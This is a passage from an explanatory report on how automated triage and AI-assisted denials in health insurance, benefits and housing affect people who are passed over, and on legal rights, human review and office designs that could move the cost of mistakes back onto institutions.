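AI could now do some of what the advocates did. In *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, published in *TIME*, Semuels (2026) writes that insurers are using AI to refuse care and that patients can use it to appeal.

One such tool is GetMyYes. According to its *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step*, a patient uploads a photo of the refusal letter and gets a free summary in plain English. In the company's made-up example, the patient has 180 days to appeal, a letter from the doctor can help, and an independent reviewer may look at the case if the insurer refuses again. For a one-off payment of $5 or $20, the tool prepares an appeal for the patient to check and send.

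A language model can also reuse arguments that have worked before. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that demands an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan. If a California regulator has already overturned such a decision, the model can use the regulator's wording.

These tools address some of the reasons people gave for not appealing, such as not knowing that they could or how to start. They do less for someone who never opens the refusal letter or has given up on the insurer. Patients may still need a doctor's letter, which a busy clinic may take weeks to write. Large hospitals with their own billing software may also benefit more than patients with a phone and $5, which could widen the gap between patients of rich and poor clinics.

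Good evidence on who uses AI to appeal, and how often they win, is hard to find. A published success rate would reveal little about whether the tools help, since people who look for one are probably more determined than those who don't. A better test would offer help at random to some people who were refused care, then compare how many with and without the offer eventually got it. Los Angeles used this kind of random offer to test its phone line for food-aid interviews.

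If the tools work, the success rate of appeals might fall. Suppose people appealed 50 of every 100 Medicare Advantage refusals instead of 11 or 12, and won half of those appeals. The success rate would drop from about 80% to 50%, but reversals would rise from nine to 25. A regulator who watched only the success rate might conclude that insurers had become more careful, or that patients were filing baseless appeals.

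### What insurers might do with more appeals

At that rate, Medicare Advantage insurers would receive about two million appeals a year, more than four times as many as in 2024. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, everyone would wait longer, including people who wrote their own letters. There was no sign of a surge in appeals by 2024, when people appealed 11.5% of refusals, compared with 11.7% the year before. The 2025 figures don't include the number of appeals, so they can't show whether that changed.

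Horný and Hoagland (2026) argue in *Health Insurance Claim Denials* that automation has made it much cheaper for insurers to issue refusals they will later reverse, and that this may be leading them to refuse more borderline claims. They add that clinics are automating their billing too, which may cause new errors.

A made-up example shows why the cost of handling an appeal matters. An insurer is deciding whether to refuse a doubtful $60 claim. Refusing it costs $40 in staff time, or $2 with software. Handling an appeal costs $200 in staff time, or $5 with software. Four in five appeals succeed, and the insurer then pays the claim.

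| Who handles refusals and appeals | Share appealed | Claim money kept | Cost of handling | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle both | 10% | $55 | $60 | −$5 |
| Software refuses, staff read appeals | 10% | $55 | $22 | $33 |
| Software refuses, staff read appeals | 60% | $31 | $122 | −$91 |
| Software handles both | 60% | $31 | $5 | $26 |

When staff did everything, the insurer had no financial reason to refuse the claim. Once software issues the refusals, refusing becomes profitable because few people appeal. If AI helps most patients appeal, refusing stops being profitable, but only while the insurer's staff have to read the appeals. If the insurer automates that too, refusing becomes profitable again, even though the insurer loses four out of five appeals.

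Real insurers have to deal with regulators and angry customers, and the success rate would probably fall as more people appealed. The example also leaves out the patient's and the clinic's time. American providers already spend a lot trying to overturn refusals, nearly $18 billion in 2023 according to a consulting estimate cited by OR Manager.

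## Does a right to human review protect the people passed over?

If insurers use software both to issue refusals and to handle appeals, a patient could be turned down twice without reaching a person. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to prevent this by giving people a right to have a human decide, or at least check what the software did. Nearly all of these rights apply to decisions, and someone whose file sits unread at the bottom of a queue may not have received a decision.

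### Is a place in the queue a decision?

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

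Suppose a benefits office ranks 1,000 claims and its staff read the top 200. If software then refuses the other 800, Article 22 of the GDPR clearly applies, since the preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies if the office sends no refusals and the ranking only determines how long people wait, or if a clerk signs the refusals without reading the files.

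The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

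The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected that defence in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

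A triage score can work in much the same way. If staff almost never open files below the cut-off, the score determines the outcome, even if the office calls it a sorting aid. A court might still treat the two situations differently, because a benefits office both ranks and decides the claims, so it can't say that somebody else has the explanation.

The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court counted the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. By the same reasoning, a ranking might not be a decision if staff often open low-ranked files and approve them. A claimant would need to know how often that happens, and usually only the office has the figures.

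Whether the right covers delay is less certain. The court interpreted "decision" broadly, but the effect on the person must still be significant. The ruling doesn't explain how to treat a ranking whose delays barely affect some claimants but cause others to lose their homes. It also doesn't settle what happens when people lose an offer they never knew about, as the low-scored patients did at the hospital that used predicted bills to choose whom to help.

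The court gave some protection to people who never complain. It described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so an office that unlawfully automates refusals is breaking the law even if no claimant objects. But if a national law authorises the automation, the claimant's main protection is the right to ask for human review, which she can use only if she knows there is something to ask about.

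The EU may change these rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a bill to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process and disagreement over its content had delayed a vote.

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version drops the general ban and keeps tight limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, an organisation can automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so having a clerk click through a list shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules. The duty to tell people could help those who were passed over, provided the organisation accepts that leaving a file unread is a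 decision.

### The EU's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if an official made the final decision. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain what the AI did and the main elements of the decision.

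The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, includes several examples that involve triage.

| What the software does | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Prioritises applications for unemployment or income support | Yes |
| Shares out limited home-care hours | Yes |
| Prioritises patients in an emergency department | Yes |
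| Flags benefit applications for a fraud check | Yes |
| Suggests which official should assess an application | No |
| Finds people who may need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | No |
| Checks claims on a health insurance policy | No |

The draft treats ranking as serious because it can affect when a person gets a benefit as well as whether they get it. That is a broader view of harm than most laws take. But the draft leaves out insurance claims, where wrongful refusals are best documented. An office might also describe its triage model as merely assigning files to officials, even if some of those officials have a year's backlog.

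The AI Act's start dates limit the right further. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act began to apply generally in August 2026 and that the EU did not delay the right to an explanation. However, Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, shows that the rules classifying these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that, in December 2026, the right exists but does not yet apply to any systems.

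In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready and compliance was costing companies more than expected. According to *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Act won't cover high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private lender that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could stay outside the rules.

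In the meantime, people can use the GDPR. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, describes a customer who wanted a phone contract but was judged financially unreliable by an algorithm. When she asked why, the company cited trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her.

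She could ask because she knew she had been turned down. BEUC wants organisations to explain significant automated decisions without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't know software was involved. Even then, a claimant who is still waiting may get no explanation if the office thinks it hasn't decided anything yet.

### American rules on insurance

By May 2026 the US Congress had not passed any significant law on AI in health care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The clearest federal rules cover Medicare Advantage. Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024) explains that an insurer can use AI to predict, for example, how long a patient will need care, but can't rely on it alone to decide whether the care is necessary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*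 (2026) adds that a health professional must review any decision to refuse care as unnecessary. In Medicaid plans run by private insurers, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make any refusal, but the rules don't mention AI.

States have gone further. Digital Health Insights reports that nine had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026. Arizona, for instance, requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer refuses it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Illinois lets only a "clinical peer" refuse care as medically unnecessary. Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI, and Texas lets its regulator inspect the software.

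These laws have two large gaps. They mostly cover refusals on medical grounds, so an insurer may still let software refuse a claim because the plan excludes the service. They also don't cover most workers with insurance through an employer, because those workers are usually in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law exempts from most state insurance rules. Two neighbours in Illinois with the same illness and the same refusal could therefore have different rights because their employers fund care differently.

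The state laws may not last either. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and an executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that executive orders alone can't cancel state laws.

Even where the laws apply, they require a person to be involved before software can refuse a request, but an insurer that leaves a request waiting hasn't refused it. In the Medicare trial, the rule that clinicians must make every refusal did not help the New Jersey patients still waiting for a first answer.

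### How American courts weigh a small chance of a large loss

When an American government body takes away a benefit, the Constitution requires it to follow a fair process. Courts usually decide how much process is enough with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. George Eldridge had received disability benefits until the government concluded, mainly from medical reports and a questionnaire, that he was no longer disabled. He could have a hearing after the payments stopped, but he wanted one before.

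The Court weighed Eldridge's interest in the money against the government's interest in avoiding the cost and trouble of more hearings. It also considered how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk. It ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so losing them for a while would usually do less harm than losing welfare, for which it had required a prior hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. It also thought medical reports were more reliable than the evidence welfare offices used. The dissenting justices pointed out that the family had lost its home and furniture, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

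The two sides also disagreed about the error rate because, as with insurers' figures, it depended on which decisions were counted. Officials reversed 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions but only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court said that such statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair.

The Court didn't turn its test into a formula, but arithmetic can show how it works. Suppose an office leaves 8,000 claims unread, and one of them, if wrongly closed, will cost the claimant $100,000 through an eviction and a long illness. Nobody knows which claim it is, so the office would have to read them all to be sure of preventing the loss. At $20 per claim, that would cost $160,000. The test therefore favours leaving the claims unread, and the claimant who loses her home has still had a fair process in the legal sense.

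The Court accepted this consequence, writing that rules of procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An office can improve its odds of finding the disastrous case by reading files from a narrower group. If it knew the case was among 400 claimants behind on rent, reading their files would cost only $8,000.

The answer also depends on how often the readers catch mistakes. In the earlier illustration, the office missed 200 people among its 8,000 unread claims, and each lost $1,000. The average loss is $25 per unread claim, so reading them at $20 each is worthwhile only if the readers catch more than 80% of the mistakes.

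The test leaves many people out. It binds the government, so it generally doesn't help someone whose private insurer or social media company ignores them. The Supreme Court has never settled whether it protects people applying for a benefit as well as those already receiving one, though many lower courts have ruled that it can.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from past patients. Some X-rays came alone, and others came with an AI model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, none of which the model had. Medical records rarely confirm what was wrong in such cases, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the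 combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. They moved their estimates towards the model's, but by less than they should have. They also treated its predictions as independent of their own judgment, when both came largely from the same image. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow may feel surer when the model predicts a problem, even though that prediction is based on the same shadow.

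The predictions helped when the model was very confident and did harm when it was unsure. The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the two sources better, most cases should go either to a person or to the software, and few to a person using the software.

The model is older, and a newer one might be more useful. The radiologists also weren't checking files that software had set aside, so we can't tell from the experiment how many missed cases a reviewer would find. But it shows that a skilled reviewer can do no better with a good tool than without one.

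Outside the experiment, critics usually complain that reviewers trust the software too much. KFF Health News cites reporting by ProPublica and others on insurers that used algorithms to refuse claims quickly, apparently with little review. The US Department of Labor sued a company that runs employers' health plans, accusing it of refusing claims in bulk without judging whether each patient needed the care. The company settled, and a fund will compensate patients. The software in that case may not have been AI, and a settlement doesn't prove the accusation.

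Some human reviews change the outcome, as many did in the Texas part of the Medicare trial. But the hospital doctors who chose patients for extra care corrected little of the software's bias.

Workload and blame may explain part of the difference. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a critique in a medical journal, describes a doctor who examines a thyroid lump and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's opinion could lead to needless treatment. Overruling it means extra paperwork, a worried patient and legal liability if the tool was right. Regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, but Toro-Tobon argues that this shifts responsibility for the tool's safety from its makers to doctors who are already short of time.

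A triage reviewer faces similar pressure in the other direction, because agreeing that a low-ranked file needs nothing takes a few seconds, while disagreeing creates an hour of work.

### The dispute over human appeals

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers several grounds for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds that none of them justifies it. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

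His 2021 essay for a general audience, Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, argues that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. He traces that finding to a 1954 work by the psychologist Paul Meehl. But Meehl mainly compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, which is a different question from whether a person can spot the formula's errors in a file that someone has asked them to reopen.

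Huq's other evidence comes from Michigan, where the state used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Of the 40,195 claims that the software tagged on its own between 2013 and 2015, about 85% were not fraudulent. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the accusations were false. Huq rightly emphasises that this is not much better than a coin toss. The rate is also about half that of the software alone, although the two groups of claims may have differed.

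Counting mistakes can also mislead. Suppose an office set aside 1,000 files, 50 of which needed attention. A reviewer reads them all, finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly selects 95 others for follow-up. The review raises the number of mistakes from 50 to 105. But if each missed person would have lost $1,000 and each needless follow-up costs $100, the review prevents $40,000 of losses and adds $9,500 of waste. If reading each file costs $20, the review still saves $10,500 overall.

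Huq's argument about fairness is harder to answer. When school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the International Baccalaureate and the British authorities used statistical models to help set grades. Huq points out that better-off families are more likely to appeal a low grade, and might win higher grades for children who didn't deserve them. If the model had favoured wealthy schools, as critics alleged, individual appeals would add to that advantage rather than correct it, because nobody appeals a grade that is too high. Figures from insurance appeals are less extreme, but they also show that poorer patients contest decisions less often.

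Huq prefers compulsory audits or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Requiring human judgement can also do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Relying on human judgement instead, the city found far fewer.

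One reply concerns dignity. Huq himself describes the feeling behind many appeals, that an institution owes people a judgment based on who they are and what they have done. That feeling doesn't depend on reviewers being more accurate. It seems strongest where nobody has looked at the case, but thirty seconds of a tired clerk's time won't satisfy it.

Another reply is that a person can take in information the software never had, such as the radiologists' clinical histories. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one employee took the trouble to investigate. An audit might have shown that the check often went wrong, but it wouldn't necessarily have found Taylor's file or helped her.

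Software could also accept new information, for example by letting applicants correct a form and try again. That works when people know which fact is wrong, so Taylor would have needed to know what the check had found.

The accountability argument is that a right to human review also protects people who never use it. BEUC argues that explanations let people discover unlawful practices, and that the risk of discovery gives companies a reason to build better systems. Each of the two European rulings on automated scores began with a customer who wanted to know why a company had turned her down. In Australia, a single test case made the government concede that its Robodebt calculations were invalid. An audit could have found those faults earlier, but someone would have had to order one and publish the results.

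Appeals and audits can work together, since appeals correct individual cases and audits look for patterns across them. But they compete for the same staff, and an office that spends its whole budget on appeals will mostly help people who already know how to complain.

### Mistakes no reviewer will see

A right to human review is least likely to help people who never learn that software sorted their file. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making when they collect someone's data. But that notice goes out before the sorting and is the same for everyone, so a claimant can't learn from it that her file fell below the cut-off. People generally have to make a request to use their rights to see the data and get an explanation. The insurance figures show that few people appeal even when they have a refusal letter.

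A right to human review also does nothing for people whose only loss is time. In the simulated radiology department, every patient with an unflagged brain bleed still got the human decision that the law guarantees, but got it later.

Some people get a review that can't help them. If a claimant never mentioned her disability on the form, a clerk who reads the same form may reach the same answer as the software. Reviewers also can't correct a system that looks for the wrong thing if they use the same criteria.

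The EU's ban on unlawful automated decisions also covers people who never complain. A regulator could enforce it without a complaint by asking an office how many low-ranked files its staff had opened and what happened to the rest.

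## Which designs move the cost of a mistake off the person passed over?

An office can protect people who never complain, without waiting for a regulator, by changing what happens to unread files or looking for its own mistakes. The office, the taxpayer or another claimant in the same queue still bears a cost. Hardly anyone has tested these designs on AI triage, so most of the evidence comes from welfare law, health insurance and housing offices where people sorted the cases.

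### Let silence count for the claimant

The simplest change is to reverse the default. An office could pay any claim that staff haven't read within 30 days, or keep paying an existing benefit until a person finds a reason to stop it, so that claimants don't have to notice a mistake. In the Suntasia case, automatic cancellation worked for almost everyone, while most people who had to cancel for themselves never did.

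If the office pays unread claims by default, it bears the cost of mistakes, because it will pay some claims it should have refused. Suppose wrongly refusing a claim costs the claimant $1,000, and wrongly paying one costs the public $500 because the office recovers half the money. If p is the chance that a claim is valid, refusing it unread costs $1,000 × p on average, and paying it unread costs $500 × (1 − p). Paying is cheaper whenever p is above one third. If nine in ten unread claims are invalid, p is only one tenth, and the office needs a different remedy.

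Fraud can lower p, because dishonest people will apply once they learn that the office pays unread claims. Random checks can deter them if the penalty is large enough. When a false claim is worth $1,000 and the office checks one paid claim in ten, cheating is profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds $9,000. If the office checks three in ten, a penalty of about $2,300 is enough. But large penalties also frighten people who made honest mistakes, and Robodebt showed how much harm an office can do when it demands money back.

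Approval by default is impossible for scarce goods such as housing. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, interviewed 44 people about decisions that public offices made without algorithms. Fifteen of them dealt with subsidised housing in the Boston area as applicants, case managers, lawyers or officials. Applicants there can wait for years, and the local housing authority removes people who don't answer its letters, often within ten days. One woman had followed up on her application for about a decade when she found that her name was gone. Staff told her, "It's not here. Reapply."

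The authority sets deadlines because a flat stands empty while staff wait for an answer. But it could offer the flat to the next person and still let the applicant who didn't reply return to her old place in the queue. She would lose one offer instead of her ten years in the queue. The people behind her would wait slightly longer than if she had been removed, but no longer than if she had answered the letter.

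### Ask for the missing fact before refusing

Some mistakes happen because the office lacks one fact. Noora Health's software missed a woman with high blood pressure because she had enrolled in the wrong category. A question about her pregnancy might have saved her.

Similarly, a housing authority in the Boston area sends applicants a letter inviting them to explain the circumstances before it refuses them because of a criminal record. Few reply, and the authority's deputy director wondered whether applicants even received the letters. One staff member waited a couple of extra days before sending a refusal or withdrawal letter to a homeless shelter, where people didn't check their post regularly. She also used Google Translate for applicants who she happened to know didn't speak English. Other applicants got this kind of help only if a staff member chose to give it.

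Karusala and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could ask for more information whenever a case falls close to the line between approval and refusal. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes a variant in which the software calls in a human reviewer instead. Most computer-science research has focused on explaining a refusal afterwards, for instance by telling applicants how much more income they would have needed. If the algorithm asks before the decision, the applicant's answer can still change the result.

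The office has to notice the gap, so the claimant only has to fill it. This may also save the office time. The housing authority's executive director said some appeals took place only so that staff could explain exactly what an application needed.

What the office does when someone doesn't reply matters more than how it words the question. Refusing everyone who doesn't reply creates another procedural denial, like the missed interviews that ended a third of food-aid applications in Los Angeles. The design protects these people too if the office passes their files to a caseworker instead.

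A rule for borderline cases also misses people whom the model confidently ranks low. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test reported high confidence every time they missed an emergency. In the made-up benefits office, half of the missed people were in the 2,000 files just below the cut-off, where a borderline rule might find them. The other half were spread over the next 6,000 files.

### Open the appeal automatically

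In Medicare Advantage, a patient or clinic has to ask the insurer to reconsider a refusal, but nobody has to request the next appeal. If the insurer upholds any part of the refusal, it must automatically send the file to an outside company that works for Medicare, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. That company has 72 hours to decide an urgent case and 30 days to decide an ordinary request for treatment. The Code of Federal Regulations already included the right to this automatic outside review in 2007.

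An insurer can't avoid the outside review by delaying an appeal. If it misses the deadline, the rules treat the appeal as denied, and the case still goes to the outside reviewer. AIS Health's *CMS Treats MA Plans to Suspension of Auto-Forward IRE Data in Stars* (2023) reports that CMS has also fined drug plans that sent on too many cases because they missed deadlines.

In Medicare Advantage, the outside reviewer rarely sides with the patient. It received 165,000 cases in 2022 and overturned 3.0% of the refusals (about 5,000), down from 7.1% in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. Patients did better in New York State, where they won 46.7% of the 51,394 outside appeals closed between May 2019 and December 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review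 experts, analysis says*.

Part of that gap comes from which cases reach the reviewer. New Yorkers have to ask for the outside review, and they and their doctors often write several letters first, so weaker cases drop out. Medicare Advantage insurers send on every refusal they uphold, but only after reversing most of the refusals that people appeal. Insurers may also concede cases they expect to lose, to protect their star ratings. Automatic referral may therefore help many patients whose files never reach the reviewer.

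A less reassuring explanation is that the patient's side of the case may be missing. The insurer assembles the file, and a patient who doesn't know about the outside review won't add a doctor's letter. The rules require insurers to make "reasonable and diligent efforts" to help gather information, but an insurer has little to gain by strengthening the case against itself.

Suppose each review costs $200, as staff review did in the earlier insurance illustration. At a 3% success rate, each reversal costs about $6,700. That may be good value for a hospital stay, but probably not for an eye test. Nearly two thirds of the 2022 cases involved doctors' services, clinic services such as lab tests, or extras such as dental and vision care. Medicare could automatically refer only the expensive or urgent refusals and let patients request review of the rest, although people with small bills and little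 money would lose some protection.

The outside review also has gaps. An insurer that dismisses an appeal without ruling on it, for example because it arrived late, doesn't have to send the file to the outside reviewer. The patient then has 65 days to request a review in writing. Above all, a refusal is reviewed only if somebody makes the first appeal. Going by KFF's figures for 2024, the outside reviewer sees only about two in every 100 refusals.

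Medicare could start the review at each refusal, but it would then have to pay for about 4.1 million reviews a year, about 25 times as many as in 2022. Without many more reviewers, everyone would wait much longer. In the model of the radiology queue, 10% more scans would raise the average wait from two hours to three hours and 40 minutes. Any design that sends staff more cases without adding staff can cause similar delays, which fall on people the system had treated correctly.

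### Keep the help running during a dispute

Waiting is often hardest for people who live on the benefit in dispute. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. Officials gave a family seven days' notice, and the family could send a written statement to a more senior official, but it couldn't argue its case in person until after the payments had stopped. The Court ruled five to three that the Constitution required a hearing before payments stopped, because an eligible family could otherwise be left with nothing to live on while it waited.

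The ruling changed who pays for delay. Suppose 100 families who each receive $200 a month dispute a cut-off, hearings take three months, and 60 families win. If payments stop at once, those 60 families go without a total of $36,000 until the office pays them back. If payments continue, the office pays $24,000 to the 40 families who lose their cases, and it may never recover that money. Continuing payments also gives the office a reason to hold hearings sooner, whereas an office that stops payments first saves money for as long as it delays.

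In his dissent, Justice Hugo Black predicted that officials would respond by investigating people for longer before giving them any help. If he was right, the ruling protected families already on welfare but delayed help for families still applying. First-time applicants, who are often the people a triage system passes over, gain nothing directly because they have no payments to continue.

Even people already receiving benefits have to act to keep them during an appeal. Under the federal rules for SNAP (food aid), a household that asks for a hearing soon after the notice keeps its benefits, at most until its current eligibility period ends, and must repay the money if it loses. People who fail to renew get no protection because their old period has ended, so the rule would not cover the San Francisco households that lost their benefits at the annual renewal.

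In a smaller example, *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* followed 453 admissions to one American nursing facility in 2024 and 2025. Forty-seven patients appealed their discharge date, and 11 won. The median time from first appeal to discharge was eight days for those who won and four for those who lost. Some of those days would have passed anyway, since patients can appeal before the date arrives. About nine in ten patients didn't appeal, and some of them may also have felt unready to go home.

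### Read some of the files nobody chose

An office can estimate how many people it misses by having staff read a random sample of the unread files. A more precise estimate requires reading more files.

Suppose the made-up office leaves 8,000 claims unread and 2% of them, or 160, needed attention. This is its miss share, the proportion of passed-over files that the system should have selected. To estimate the share within one percentage point, 95% of the time, the standard formula is

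n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where n is the number of files, p is the miss share and d is the margin of error. With p at 0.02 and d at 0.01, n comes to about 753. Because that is a sizeable part of the 8,000 files, a standard correction reduces it to about 690. At $20 a file, the check costs $13,800, while reading all the unread files would cost $160,000.

A margin of one point leaves the miss rate quite uncertain. If the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the office has missed between 80 and 240 people. Staff found 800 people who needed help among the selected claims, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 23%. Halving the margin would take about 2,190 files. To check whether two equal groups fare differently, the office would need about 630 files from each just to estimate each group's share within a point.

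The sample directly helps only about 14 of the 160 missed people. If half of the missed people were in the 2,000 files just below the cut-off, reading 690 of those files instead would have found about 28. In that case, the office gives up help for about 14 people to get information, which is hard to defend if nobody acts on the result.

A regulator could make the office act by fining it for each missed case in the sample. Each one represents about 11.6 missed cases among all the unread files, so a fine of $11,600 would make the office bear the $1,000 that each missed person loses. The office would then save money by spending $40,000 to read another 2,000 claims if that caught half of the missed people, because its expected fines would fall by $80,000. Independent readers would have to check the sample, since the office would have an incentive to overlook its own mistakes.

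The health department's inspector general checked a random sample of Medicare Advantage refusals and judged 13% of them wrong. Estimating that share to within one percentage point would take a larger sample of about 4,350 files, still a small fraction of the 4.1 million refusals.

Randomly selected files are also better training data than complaints, because they include people who never complain. But the people reviewing them see only what is in the file, so they won't notice anything a claimant left out unless someone phones her.

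### Keep some places for a lottery or for walk-ins

An office can also reserve some staff time for people the model didn't choose. Suppose the made-up office still reads 2,000 claims, but fills only 1,800 of those places with the top-ranked claims and draws the other 200 at random from the rest. Every claimant then has at least a 2.4% chance of reaching a person.

The people just above the old cut-off lose out. If 20 of the 200 claims that lost a guaranteed place needed attention, the lottery would find only about four people who did, and 16 more people would go without help. This is the clearest case of taking attention from people in greater need, so a lottery over the whole pile would find more of them only if the model were quite bad.

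A lottery among claims close to the cut-off is much easier to defend. If the model can't reliably distinguish the claim ranked 1,900 from the one ranked 2,100, drawing lots between them loses almost no accuracy. It also spreads the model's mistakes, so a person whom the model always scores slightly too low would sometimes get through instead of losing every time she applied.

Walk-in services differ because people decide for themselves whether to come. In the district near Chennai where Karusala and colleagues met 29 of their participants, the most senior official, the district collector, receives petitions every Monday, and officials from the local offices must attend. The researchers watched an aid worker hand an application to the collector, who called over the official responsible and told him to deal with it.

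However, the office was a 45-minute bus ride away, and going there meant losing a day's pay. Women in one village said they couldn't speak "well or courageously" to officials. Applicants who went alone to a lower official several times still didn't learn the proper procedure. Walk-in offices help people who can turn up and argue, so they do little for someone who doesn't know her file is stuck. A phone line is easier to use, but only half of the food-aid applicants in Los Angeles who could start their own interviews by phone did so.

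### Pay someone to do the contesting

The Indian families in Karusala and colleagues' study belonged to the Irula, a historically marginalised tribal community. They were applying for a free deed to the land where they wanted a house. The process took years, and officials often demanded bribes, forgot applications or said they had never received them.

Two aid workers from the community took on much of the work. They told families to copy every application before handing it in. They went back every week or two and asked the official to sign and date the copy, so that he couldn't later deny having seen it. If he still did nothing, they filed a freedom-of-information request to find out where the application was. They also went door to door and listed which documents each family lacked.

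In the Boston area, case managers and lawyers translated between applicants and the housing authority. A tenant facing the loss of her home after an incident might apologise and promise it wouldn't happen again. A lawyer would explain that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and describe the changes to her care that would prevent a recurrence. Both versions describe the same facts, but the authority has a legal duty to consider the lawyer's. One case manager said the authority becomes "kind of flexible" once a lawyer is involved.

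The help worked for people who would never have contested a decision alone. The housing authority refused to give priority to a woman from El Salvador, and she appealed only because her case manager persuaded and guided her. She won, but she still didn't know why the authority had refused her, and she said she wouldn't appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody. A clearer refusal letter would probably have done little for her.

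Intermediaries move the work of contesting a decision to a charity, often without moving any of it to the office that made the mistake. Karusala and colleagues argue that the institution should do more of this work. They want offices to make a serious effort to reach people before removing them from a list, and to publish the exceptions they are willing to make. They also suggest that a system could ask applicants whether they want an advocate to contact them. When refusing an application, an office could offer other benefits the person qualifies for, as long as it still explained the right to appeal. Krzysztof Gajos, one of the researchers, told Harvard SEAS that algorithms could also identify people who are unlikely to apply on their own and may need encouragement.

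The study is small, and the Indian families were already getting help, since the researchers met them through a charity. It can't show how many more people would win with an intermediary, but it does show how people found one. In India, aid workers went looking for families, which protects people who don't seek help themselves. In the Boston area, refusal letters listed legal services, but applicants didn't necessarily use them. Legal aid was also scarce there, and most of it went to people at risk of losing a home rather than to those the authority had refused one. AI tools that write appeals could free some of the lawyers' time, but they can't accompany a frightened applicant to a hearing.

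Relying on lawyers to correct mistakes also creates a fairness problem. When a lawyer restores a client's place on a waiting list, everyone below that place moves down, including applicants the authority removed by mistake who have no lawyer. If the authority fixed the problem of undelivered letters, it would help all the applicants removed by mistake.

### What people want from a review

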